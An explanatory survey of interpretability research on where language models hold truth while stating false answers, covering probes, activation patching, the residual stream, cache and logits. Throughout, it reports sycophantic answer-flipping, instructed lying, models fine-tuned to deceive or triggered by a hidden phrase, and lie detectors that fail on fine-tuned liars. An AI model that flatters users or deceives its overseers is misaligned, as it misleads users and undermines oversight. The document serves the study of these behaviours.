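# Where language models store information that conflicts with their stated answers

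## Background: answers that contradict what a model represents

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before writing each piece, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record. Sometimes the activations contain evidence for one answer while the model writes another. Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, has tried to determine where this evidence is located and whether it affects what the model writes.

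In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a model a four-choice science question, and it correctly picked (D), Helium. They then asked the same question but added a sentence in which the user said, without giving an argument, that they believed the answer was (B). The model picked (B), Hydrogen.

The first answer could have been luck, so Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly unaided and still chose the correct content after they swapped the letters, and then the texts, of the right option and each wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the correct answer on 32.8 percent of the remaining questions. The model could answer these questions without a user's opinion, but this does not show that it still represents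 helium as correct when it writes hydrogen. The user's remark may have changed the model's internal state too, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

### Four kinds of contradiction

The helium case is an instance of sycophancy, which means giving up a correct answer to agree with the user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, first ask each question without a user's opinion and record the model's answer. They then count only the cases where a user's stated view changes that answer. Counting every case where a model agrees with a mistaken user would include questions that it gets wrong anyway.

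An honest error is a wrong answer given when the prompt contains no wrong opinion or instruction to lie, and nobody has trained the model to give that answer. The model may never have learnt the fact, in which case there is no correct answer to find in its activations. In some cases, the correct answer can still be decoded from them. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to return the correct value from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a simple classifier trained on last-layer activations picked the correct value in 73.9 percent of the trials where the model had written a wrong one, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance.

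In instructed lying, a model asserts a falsehood because someone told it to. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond incorrectly when judging factual statements True or False, but it still gave the correct verdict on 40 percent of them. Instructed lying and sycophancy may use some of the same internal components. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the components of seven models by how strongly they contribute to each behavior, and the two rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.93.

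Finally, developers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, until it gives false answers by itself. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made models that err systematically when the name Bob appears in the prompt and answer correctly when the name is Alice. The claim that a model "really" holds the truth is weakest for fine-tuned models like these. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, and point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learnt to say so without any belief about it. They surveyed seven families of models that other groups had fine-tuned to deceive or to conceal something, and found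 limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also require the belief to be active in the context where the lie occurs, so a correct answer when the name is Alice, or before the user mentioned hydrogen, is not enough.

Prompted lies can raise a similar doubt, since a model asked to play a role may take on the role's beliefs. Still, results for one kind of contradictory answer can't be assumed to hold for another. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors that use activations or output probabilities. On prompted lies, their median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.81 and 0.85. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models that had learnt to lie through fine-tuning and whose written reasoning showed the contrary belief.

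### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Such a model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for the token at each position in the sequence.

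A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward block. Each of these components computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the residual stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation. A researcher can therefore work out what one component contributed and subtract it.

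Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads working in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 per layer, or 1,024 in total. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at each position that could supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head then applies a linear transformation to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, this lets a model use an earlier "baseball" to determine the sense of "bat". Attention is also the only way the user's "(B)" can influence the position where the model is about to write its answer. Feed-forward blocks instead apply the same transformation to each position separately, and Barez and colleagues associate them with reshaping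 features and recalling facts.

When a language model generates text, it computes each new token using the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These are usually stored at every layer in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) explains that each cache entry is a fixed function of the residual stream at the same token position. The cache is therefore not a memory independent of the residual stream.

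After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's residual stream by an output matrix, the unembedding, to produce a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The relative odds of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, and a token whose logit exceeds another's by 4 is about 55 times as likely. A sampling procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The stated answer is the resulting text, which can differ even from the answer with the highest logit. If "D" has a probability of 60 percent and "B" has 40 percent, a sampler that follows the probabilities will write "B" two times in five.

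### Eliciting latent knowledge

Before chat assistants were in wide use, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the general problem of training an AI system to report what it has represented. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. One such plan might be to tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow.

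An obvious approach is to add a second component, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train it on easy scenes, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it stays accurate on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues object that two different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would conclude. They agree on every easy scene, so the training data do not favour the honest direct translator. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the simulator does better in training because it reproduces them. The objection shows that a reporter can perform well on questions people can check and still be a simulator, but not that training will produce one.

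EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short statement by a research group that works on open models, explains why asking a language model questions, though the easiest approach, is not enough to find out what it represents. People write many false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the truest, and the sampler may not pick the most likely one. Asking is even less reliable if the model has learnt deceptive behaviour. Mallen and colleagues therefore reframe the problem as finding patterns in the activations that point to the truth even when the output does not.

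Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream at every token position and after each of its 32 layers, so anyone training a readout must first choose which position and layer to read from. Mallen and colleagues found that early layers gave little signal of any kind, and that readouts from middle layers held up better in new conditions than readouts from late ones. Where the knowledge is stored also affects who can recover it. If the logits contained all of it, anyone with access to the model's output probabilities could recover it. Recovering knowledge held only in the residual stream, or in the cache from earlier tokens, requires access to the model's internals.

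### Tools for reading

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learnt weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, and if the activations for true and false statements separate along it, that vector is a truth direction. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones can also give a truth direction, and takes less compute because it requires no training.

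High accuracy can overstate what a probe has found in a model. The probe may have learned a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training examples, or, if it is a large network, it may be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks as a check. The researcher trains the same type of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity accounts for most of its success.

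Many studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", which helps when a probe's scores all shift up or down on a new kind of data. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary factual statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, where AUROC fell to about 0.55. This fits poorly with the idea of a single truth signal that every probe will find, although a probe trained on all their kinds of data together did well on all of them. Values near 0 are also informative. Mallen and colleagues scored probes on cases where the right answer differs from the wrong one the model was trained to give, so 1 means a probe's scores perfectly track the right answer and 0 means they perfectly track the wrong one.

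The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer and shows which token ranks highest there. Applied at every layer, it shows how an answer develops, but it is reliable only if the middle layers represent information in the same format as the last one. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Because that correction is trained to match the model's final output, the tuned lens tends to show that output early and miss intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues note that a signal in the residual stream can influence a later step before it points towards any answer token, in which case the logit lens does not reveal it.

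### Tools for intervening

Reading cannot show that information does anything. For that, researchers change the activations and watch the answer.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the helium case there is a plain run, which ends in D, and a misled run, which ends in B. The experimenter repeats the misled run but, at one chosen layer and position, substitutes the activation recorded in the plain run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. To measure the effect, take the logit of D minus the logit of B in each run and compute

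score = (patched − target) / (plain − target)

where "target" is the misled run that receives the patch. Suppose the difference is 4 in the plain run, −3 in the misled run and 2.2 after patching. The score is (2.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.2/7, or about 0.74. A score of 0 means that the patch recovered nothing of the original answer, and 1 that it recovered all of it. The number is a share of the logit gap, not a probability. In this example the misled model favoured B by about 20 to 1 and the patched model favours D by about 9 to 1, and the preference had already switched once the score passed 3/7, or 0.43.

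Barez and colleagues warn that the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patch can overshoot, and if the two original runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes huge. A high score can also be trivial. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives exactly 1, since the logits depend on nothing else. How early the score begins to rise, or how small a component is enough to raise it, is more informative.

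Ablation removes part of a model's activations instead of replacing it. The experimenter may set an attention head's output to zero, or subtract from the residual stream only the component along one direction, such as a truth direction. Ablation is less precise than patching. Chen and colleagues explain that patching a head between two runs that differ only in the user's opinion replaces only what the opinion changed, while zeroing the head also removes everything else it contributes. Damage to those other functions can be mistaken for an effect on the answer, so a careful study also reports how the model performs on questions without the opinion.

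Steering adds a vector, multiplied by a strength, to a model's activations. The vector may come from a probe's weights or from a difference between average activations. If steering along a truth direction reliably makes answers truer, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would.

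### Present, readable, used

Every experiment on this subject answers one of three questions, and reports of the results often run them together.

Researchers can test whether information is present in a model's activations by training a probe to predict the answer from them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, that is evidence that the activations determine the answer at least in part. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because another probe might have succeeded. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model worked out the answer. The activations over a whole prompt contain the question itself, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to answer it from them, doing work that the model never did. Barez and colleagues raise this concern when they distinguish between what a probe can compute from a representation and what the representation encodes.

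How easily information can be read from a model depends on the method used to read it. A linear probe that needs few examples and still works under new conditions is better evidence about the model's own representation than a deep network that needs thousands. Barez and colleagues discuss one proposal to score probes by both accuracy and simplicity. The logit lens may miss information that a linear probe finds, and what either method finds may differ from what the model's later layers can pick up.

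Only intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds, and the result can differ sharply from what the probe suggests. Tiwari and colleagues took a truth probe for the instructed-lying task and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into thousands of candidate features. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between True and False was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of answers, against 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12.2 percent against 8.5, but the order stayed the same. The flips did not restore honesty. In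 one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 from False to True, with no gain in accuracy. The features on both lists clearly affect the verdict, but these results don't show that the model uses them to determine what is true.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3 14B, a linear readout often recovered a word's category, but the same directions only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. When an ablation doesn't change the output, the model may still have been using the ablated information, because a second copy elsewhere in the network can do the same job.

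## What the residual stream, the attention cache and the logits can each contain

When a model writes a false answer, the true one might be in its residual stream, key-value cache or logits. A transformer computes both the cache and the logits from the residual stream, so the true answer can be in more than one of them.

### Keys, values and logits

Write h(p, ℓ) for the residual stream at position p as it enters layer ℓ. Number the layers from 0, so that in a model with L layers h(p, L) is the state after the last one. An attention head at layer ℓ computes

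key(p, ℓ) = rotate(norm(h(p, ℓ)) · W_K, p)

value(p, ℓ) = norm(h(p, ℓ)) · W_V

Here norm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learnt weight. W_K and W_V are matrices fixed after training. The rotation turns pairs of numbers in the key through angles that depend only on the position p, which lets the head take word order into account. Calculating a key or a value therefore requires only the residual stream at that position and layer, the position number and the weights.

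*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the head's weighted sum at the current position t uses the keys and values of every earlier token but only the current token's query. A model therefore doesn't need to store old queries.

After the last layer, the model computes

logits(t) = norm(h(t, L)) · W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Only the current position appears in this formula. No layer computes keys or values from h(t, L), so whatever the last layer writes can affect later tokens only through the token that the sampler picks. Anything already in the residual stream when it enters a layer can also reach later tokens through that layer's cache.

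### Running a model without its cache

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* directly checks these equations on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the cached keys and values, recomputed them from the residual stream at the same layer, and compared the two number by number. In every layer with ordinary attention, the difference was exactly zero. They also had each model explain why the sky is blue, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens with and without the cache, but generation without it took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long because the whole text had to be rerun for each token.

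Google's Gemma 3 4B was a partial exception. In 29 of its 34 layers it uses sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. The recomputed values matched in these layers too, but the keys did not. The researchers attribute this to the model rotating these keys according to their place in the window, so a recomputation also needs that local position. It must also use the right rotation angles for each type of layer. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a base frequency of 10,000 for the sliding-window layers and 1 million for the others. A layer-by-layer recomputation that ignored the window cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 49.2 percent to 25.0 percent, which is about chance. The recomputation lacked information about position and masking, rather than a fact that only the cache contained.

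Engineers already save memory by recomputing a layer's keys and values from its input. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores a compressed copy of each layer's normalised input and rebuilds the keys and values when the model needs them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* proposes storing only one vector per token for all layers. That can work only if the model reruns the layers in between, because the key at layer 20 depends on the residual stream at layer 20. For locating knowledge, the useful relation is between a layer's keys and values and the residual stream at that same layer, because the vector at layer 0 encodes little more than the token's identity and the model has not yet worked out anything about the statement.

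Rounding can make a model produce different text with the cache than without it. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on 700 school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with five random seeds and three ways of picking tokens. In all 31,500 pairs of runs, the text with the cache differed somewhere from the text without it. The two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, no tokens changed. Thirty matching tokens from one prompt therefore do not guarantee matching text in every set-up.

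Chodavarapu and Xu also conclude that the discrepancy is in the cache and not in the residual stream, since copying residual-stream activations from the cached run into the uncached run did not remove it. But they copied the activations only at the first generation step, and each later step writes new keys and values with new rounding errors. They call this an argument by elimination and say that the missing test is to patch the cache directly. Even if they are right, the cache would hold accumulated rounding errors, not a second record of whether a statement is true.

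In some current models, a layer can read cache entries that another layer produced. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes small models that share cache entries across layers, and larger ones whose global layers reuse the keys as values. Other models cache one compressed vector per token and rebuild each head's keys and values from it. An experimenter has to find out which layer produced an entry, but the entry is still computed from the residual stream at the same token position.

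### Earlier positions or the last one

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* states that the residual vectors at layer ℓ for *all* positions from 1 to t determine the next-token probabilities, so the cache adds no information once all these vectors are known. The vector at the last position is enough by itself only after the final layer.

To demonstrate the condition, the researchers gave a small model two prompts, one asking for the capital of Australia and one asking what language people speak in France. Replacing the second prompt's entire residual stream with the first's, at any layer, made the model answer "Canberra" with exactly the first prompt's probabilities. Replacing the entire stream almost has to give this result, because the same weights then process the same numbers. If they had replaced only the last position at an early layer, later attention heads could still have read "France"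 from earlier positions.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a certain nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues removed the switch by replacing the phrase's starting vectors with noise, then restored the original activations in selected places. Restoring all the positions of the phrase brought back about 100 percent of the preference for French, even at the first layer. Restoring only the last position had little effect in the earliest layers, but the effect grew over layers 3 to 7 as attention heads brought the information to that position.

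The signal for French was spread over several positions at layer 0 and was at the last position after layer 7, but it was in the residual stream the whole time. Asking whether the truth is in the cache or in the residual stream therefore means asking whether it is at earlier tokens, from which the model can still retrieve it, or has already reached the token where the answer begins.

One layer's cache may hold less than the residual stream it comes from. In Gemma 3 4B, a residual vector has 2,560 numbers, while each layer stores 1,024 numbers of keys and 1,024 of values per token. The values alone must lose at least 1,536 dimensions. Another layer has different matrices and may keep what this one loses. Over all 34 layers, the cache holds 69,632 numbers per token. The attention head then adds together the values from many positions, so a later token receives a mixture rather than the separate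 entries. Only experiments can show which of these entries real models read, and for what.

### What survives in the logits

Counting dimensions suggests that the logits, the model's scores for the next token, can preserve most of the information in the residual stream they are computed from. Gemma 4 31B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives the size of its residual stream as 5,376. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same 5,376 numbers, so the logits provide about 49 equations for each unknown number in the residual stream.

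*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that the log-probabilities of D + 1 tokens can contain everything in a final normalised state with D dimensions. Subtracting one of these log-probabilities from each of the others gives D differences, which are a linear function of the state. If that function has full rank, the state can be recovered from the differences. Some tokens have nearly redundant output vectors, so in practice Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 random tokens.

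They then trained another model to reconstruct hidden prompts. Given these compressed scores from a single step of Llama 2, it recovered 27.0 percent of prompts exactly. An earlier method that used the whole distribution recovered 26.6 percent, so the compression evidently lost little useful information.

The logits lose some of the information in the final residual stream vector. Normalisation removes the vector's length, so doubling every entry leaves the output unchanged. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output either. Some directions in the vector can also have almost no effect on the logits because of the unembedding. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, and neurons that write almost exclusively to them.

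In earlier layers, directions that barely affect the logits can carry information that the model uses. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least "dark", and shows that some components in Llama 2 can communicate through them. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested whether models use these directions when a passage contradicts well-known facts. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, they shuffled the dark part of the residual stream between token positions. A logit lens at these layers would show almost nothing of that part. The model had preferred the passage's answer to the real-world one in 88 percent of cases, and the shuffle reduced this to 22 percent. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, reduced it only to 81 percent.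 Accuracy on questions about cities, asked without a passage, barely changed. The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the preference fell from 83 to 65 percent.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives the general rule that adding a vector δ to the final state changes the logits by exactly W_U δ, so measurements of the output can reveal only that part of the change. Even small changes in the logits can matter, however. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final states of ten models along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. These directions carry a large share of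 the difference between the logits of the two leading tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Shifting both logits equally doesn't affect which token leads, so a small change in their difference can matter more than a large shift they share.

Because the logits are a linear function of the final normalised state, any linear probe on the logits is equivalent to a linear probe on that state. If the unembedding has full rank, any linear probe on that state is also equivalent to one on the logits. In that case, a linear probe on internal activations can beat one on the full set of logits only if it reads an earlier layer, another position or the length that normalisation discards, or if the logit probe is held back by a practical limit such as too little training data or rounding.

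However, almost nobody outside a laboratory sees the full set of logits. An interface that reports the top 20 scores gives 19 independent differences and the names of 20 tokens, far short of the roughly 4,600 log-probabilities that Nazir and colleagues estimate they would need for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A single token from a vocabulary of 262,000 carries at most 18 bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information passes through each of these bottlenecks.

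### An example with two numbers

A toy model has a residual stream of only two numbers, (t, a). The user asks it whether a statement is true, and t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The value of a is the model's tendency to say "yes", which the user's remarks have pushed to −2. This example leaves out normalisation, which would rescale both possible states equally.

Suppose the output vector for "yes" is (0, 1) and the one for "no" is (0, −1). The logits are then −2 for "yes" and +2 for "no", and the probability of "no" is

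1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982

whatever t is. If the statement is true, this is a wrong answer, and nothing in the logits gives it away. Yet a probe that reads the first number recovers the truth every time. So could a later token: if the value matrix of some attention head picks out the first number, the cache contains t, and a later position that attends to this one with weight 0.9 receives 0.9t.

If the output vector for "yes" is instead (0.1, 1), the logit for "yes" becomes −1.9 for a true statement and −2.1 for a false one, and the probability of "no" becomes 0.980 or 0.984, respectively. "No" is still the most likely answer in both cases, but anyone who sees the exact probabilities can tell whether the statement is true. Someone who sees only the text would need about 15,000 sampled answers to the same question to distinguish the two cases with 95 percent accuracy.

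The truth can also disappear from the residual stream between a middle layer and the last. Suppose a late feed-forward block reads t and adds (−t, 0). The state becomes (0, −2), and neither a probe on the final state nor any analysis of the logits can recover t. But the layers before that block have already cached their keys and values, so later tokens can still read t from them. Real models have thousands of dimensions and rarely cancel anything this exactly, but every component can add a vector that opposes what earlier components wrote.

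### Why presence alone settles little

In the first version of the example, t leaves no trace in the logits because its weight is exactly zero. Ordinary training almost never produces such exact coincidences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last position. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. The first case is ruled out because at least one setting of the weights separates the prompts. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead into it. The paper also reports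 about 5 billion comparisons between the states of 100,000 prompts, none of which found two identical states.

If a prompt states an unsolved conjecture, the last position's final state therefore identifies the conjecture and, in a strict sense, determines whether it is true, even though neither the model nor any person may be able to work out the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the information is still present when a probe fails, but they prove this only for the wording of the prompt. Recovering even the wording is hard, because their algorithm needs the activations at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last position to future work.

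A claim that truth is "gone" by the last layer usually means that simple readouts no longer find it there, though the model may still be using it. In the middle layers of Gaperon-8B, probes trained on ordinary French text gave the Latin trigger almost no chance of being French, yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal was at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. This explanation is less certain than the probes' failure, because they also report that the French direction is poorly defined in those layers. They add that corrupting a whole position also damages the model's other abilities.

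### The hypotheses restated

*Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a personal web page on interpretability from Oliver's Notes, treats "the model knows X" as shorthand for a claim about one readout. A usable hypothesis must specify the position, layer and readout, and, separately, whether the model uses what the readout extracts.

"The knowledge is in the residual stream" usually means that a simple readout of h(t, ℓ) gives the true answer at some layer ℓ, where t is the position just before the model starts a false answer. By the last layer, there may be no simple readout that still gives the true answer.

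The logit hypothesis adds that the truth is still present in h(t, L) and that a readout can recover it from the scores. Whether it can be recovered depends heavily on how many scores the readout uses. In the second version of the two-number example, a readout can recover the truth from the exact scores for "yes" and "no", but not from knowing only which token scored higher.

Under the cache hypothesis, a readout can find the truth in the keys or values of an earlier position p. The model computes these from the residual stream h(p, ℓ), so the truth must be there too. The cache hypothesis therefore differs from the ordinary residual-stream hypothesis only if an equally simple readout at the last position fails or does clearly worse.

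The residual stream, the attention cache and the logits can all contain information about the same fact. A model might compute at a statement's final word that the statement is false, copy the result to the last position in a middle layer, and leave a weak trace of it in the logits. All three can also lack the information, for instance when a fact is in the model's weights but the prompt never causes the model to retrieve it.

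Whether the model uses the information must be tested separately in the residual stream, the attention cache and the logits. If changing the cached values at earlier positions changes the answer, the model uses something stored there, but only a sufficiently narrow change can show that it is the truth. Oliver's Notes lists several possible reasons why a true answer can be readable inside the model but missing from its output: a later component suppresses it, the steps that would move it into a direction the unembedding reads are missing, its probability is spread over several wordings, or instruction tuning diverts the output. These explanations predict different experimental results. Removing a suppressing attention head should raise the probability of the true answer if suppression kept it out of the output, but should have little effect if the information never reached a direction the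 unembedding reads.

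## Reading truth from the residual stream when the answer is false

To support the residual-stream hypothesis, an experiment must find a simple readout that still yields the true answer when the model gives a false one. The first attempts, in 2022 and 2023, used models far weaker than today's. Researchers still use the methods from those experiments, and work from 2026 has several of the same weaknesses.

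### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels may learn human mistakes along with the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that searches for a truth direction without labels. CCS relies on the logical rule that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one.

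They wrote out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each version. These differ in an uninteresting way, because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

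consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. If it always output 0, its confidence loss would be 0 and its consistency loss would be 1. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The losses do not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

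Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

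Two details weaken this apparent evidence that a model retains knowledge when it answers falsely. First, a series of *correctly* answered questions affected the model in a similar way, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the bad example, may have confused it. Second, the robust result came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text. In the decoder, which writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, almost as much as that of the answers themselves. Most chat models today have only a decoder. Burns and colleagues also did not test their method on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

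### True and false statements in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) began by using activation patching to find where in the residual stream to look for truth information. They gave Llama-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the last statement true. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the output from FALSE towards TRUE.

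Three groups of positions and layers mattered. One probably represents the city. Another already encodes the verdict, since the model's output step turns it directly into words like "true". The third covers the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. A vector there can summarise the whole statement, and changing it changes the verdict, so Marks and Tegmark proposed that it stores whether the statement is true. Patching alone can't establish that, because it also copies everything else that distinguishes Toronto from Chicago there.

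They therefore trained probes on the vector at the full stop, in layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. This time the prompt did not ask the model to judge anything. Their preferred probe uses the difference in means,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. The score of a new statement is the dot product of θ with its vector. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, can find a different direction. Suppose that some other feature, such as the topic, lies partly along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This helps it to classify the training statements, but the tilted weights no longer point along the direction in which truth varies. For new statements of the same kind as the training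 data, Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction to θ using the covariance of the data.

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the same with "smaller", were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Training on statements together with their opposites helped. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were opposite in the early layers of the 13B model, then at right angles, and aligned only in later layers. A probe trained on one kind of sentence in one layer may therefore detect something narrower than truth, such as whether a city and a country are closely associated.

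Marks and Tegmark tested whether the probes detect more than likely text by using negated statements, where likelihood and truth often conflict. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B ranks "France" highest among countries. Across negated translations, the correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.89. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the models linearly represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

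Finally, they added θ to the vectors at the end of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and scored the change in the model's verdict from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a verdict as confident as on real statements of the opposite kind). They derived θ from statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on Spanish translations. In the 13B model, the difference in means scored 0.85 for making false statements pass as true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, although its classification accuracy was similar. Puzzlingly, a difference in means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though that direction is a poor guide to truth. Changing the verdict therefore doesn't show that a direction is the truth direction.

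In these experiments, the false statements were in the prompt, and the model's task was to judge them correctly. Marks and Tegmark explicitly leave aside wrong answers that a model gives because someone told it to. They locate an assessment of truth in the residual stream, but they do not test whether it is still there when the model's own answer is false.

### Bob's answers and Alice's

Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to err when the prompt names Bob and answer correctly when it names Alice. They built 12 datasets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight base models, of up to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models. Bob's errors follow a rule. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as correct.

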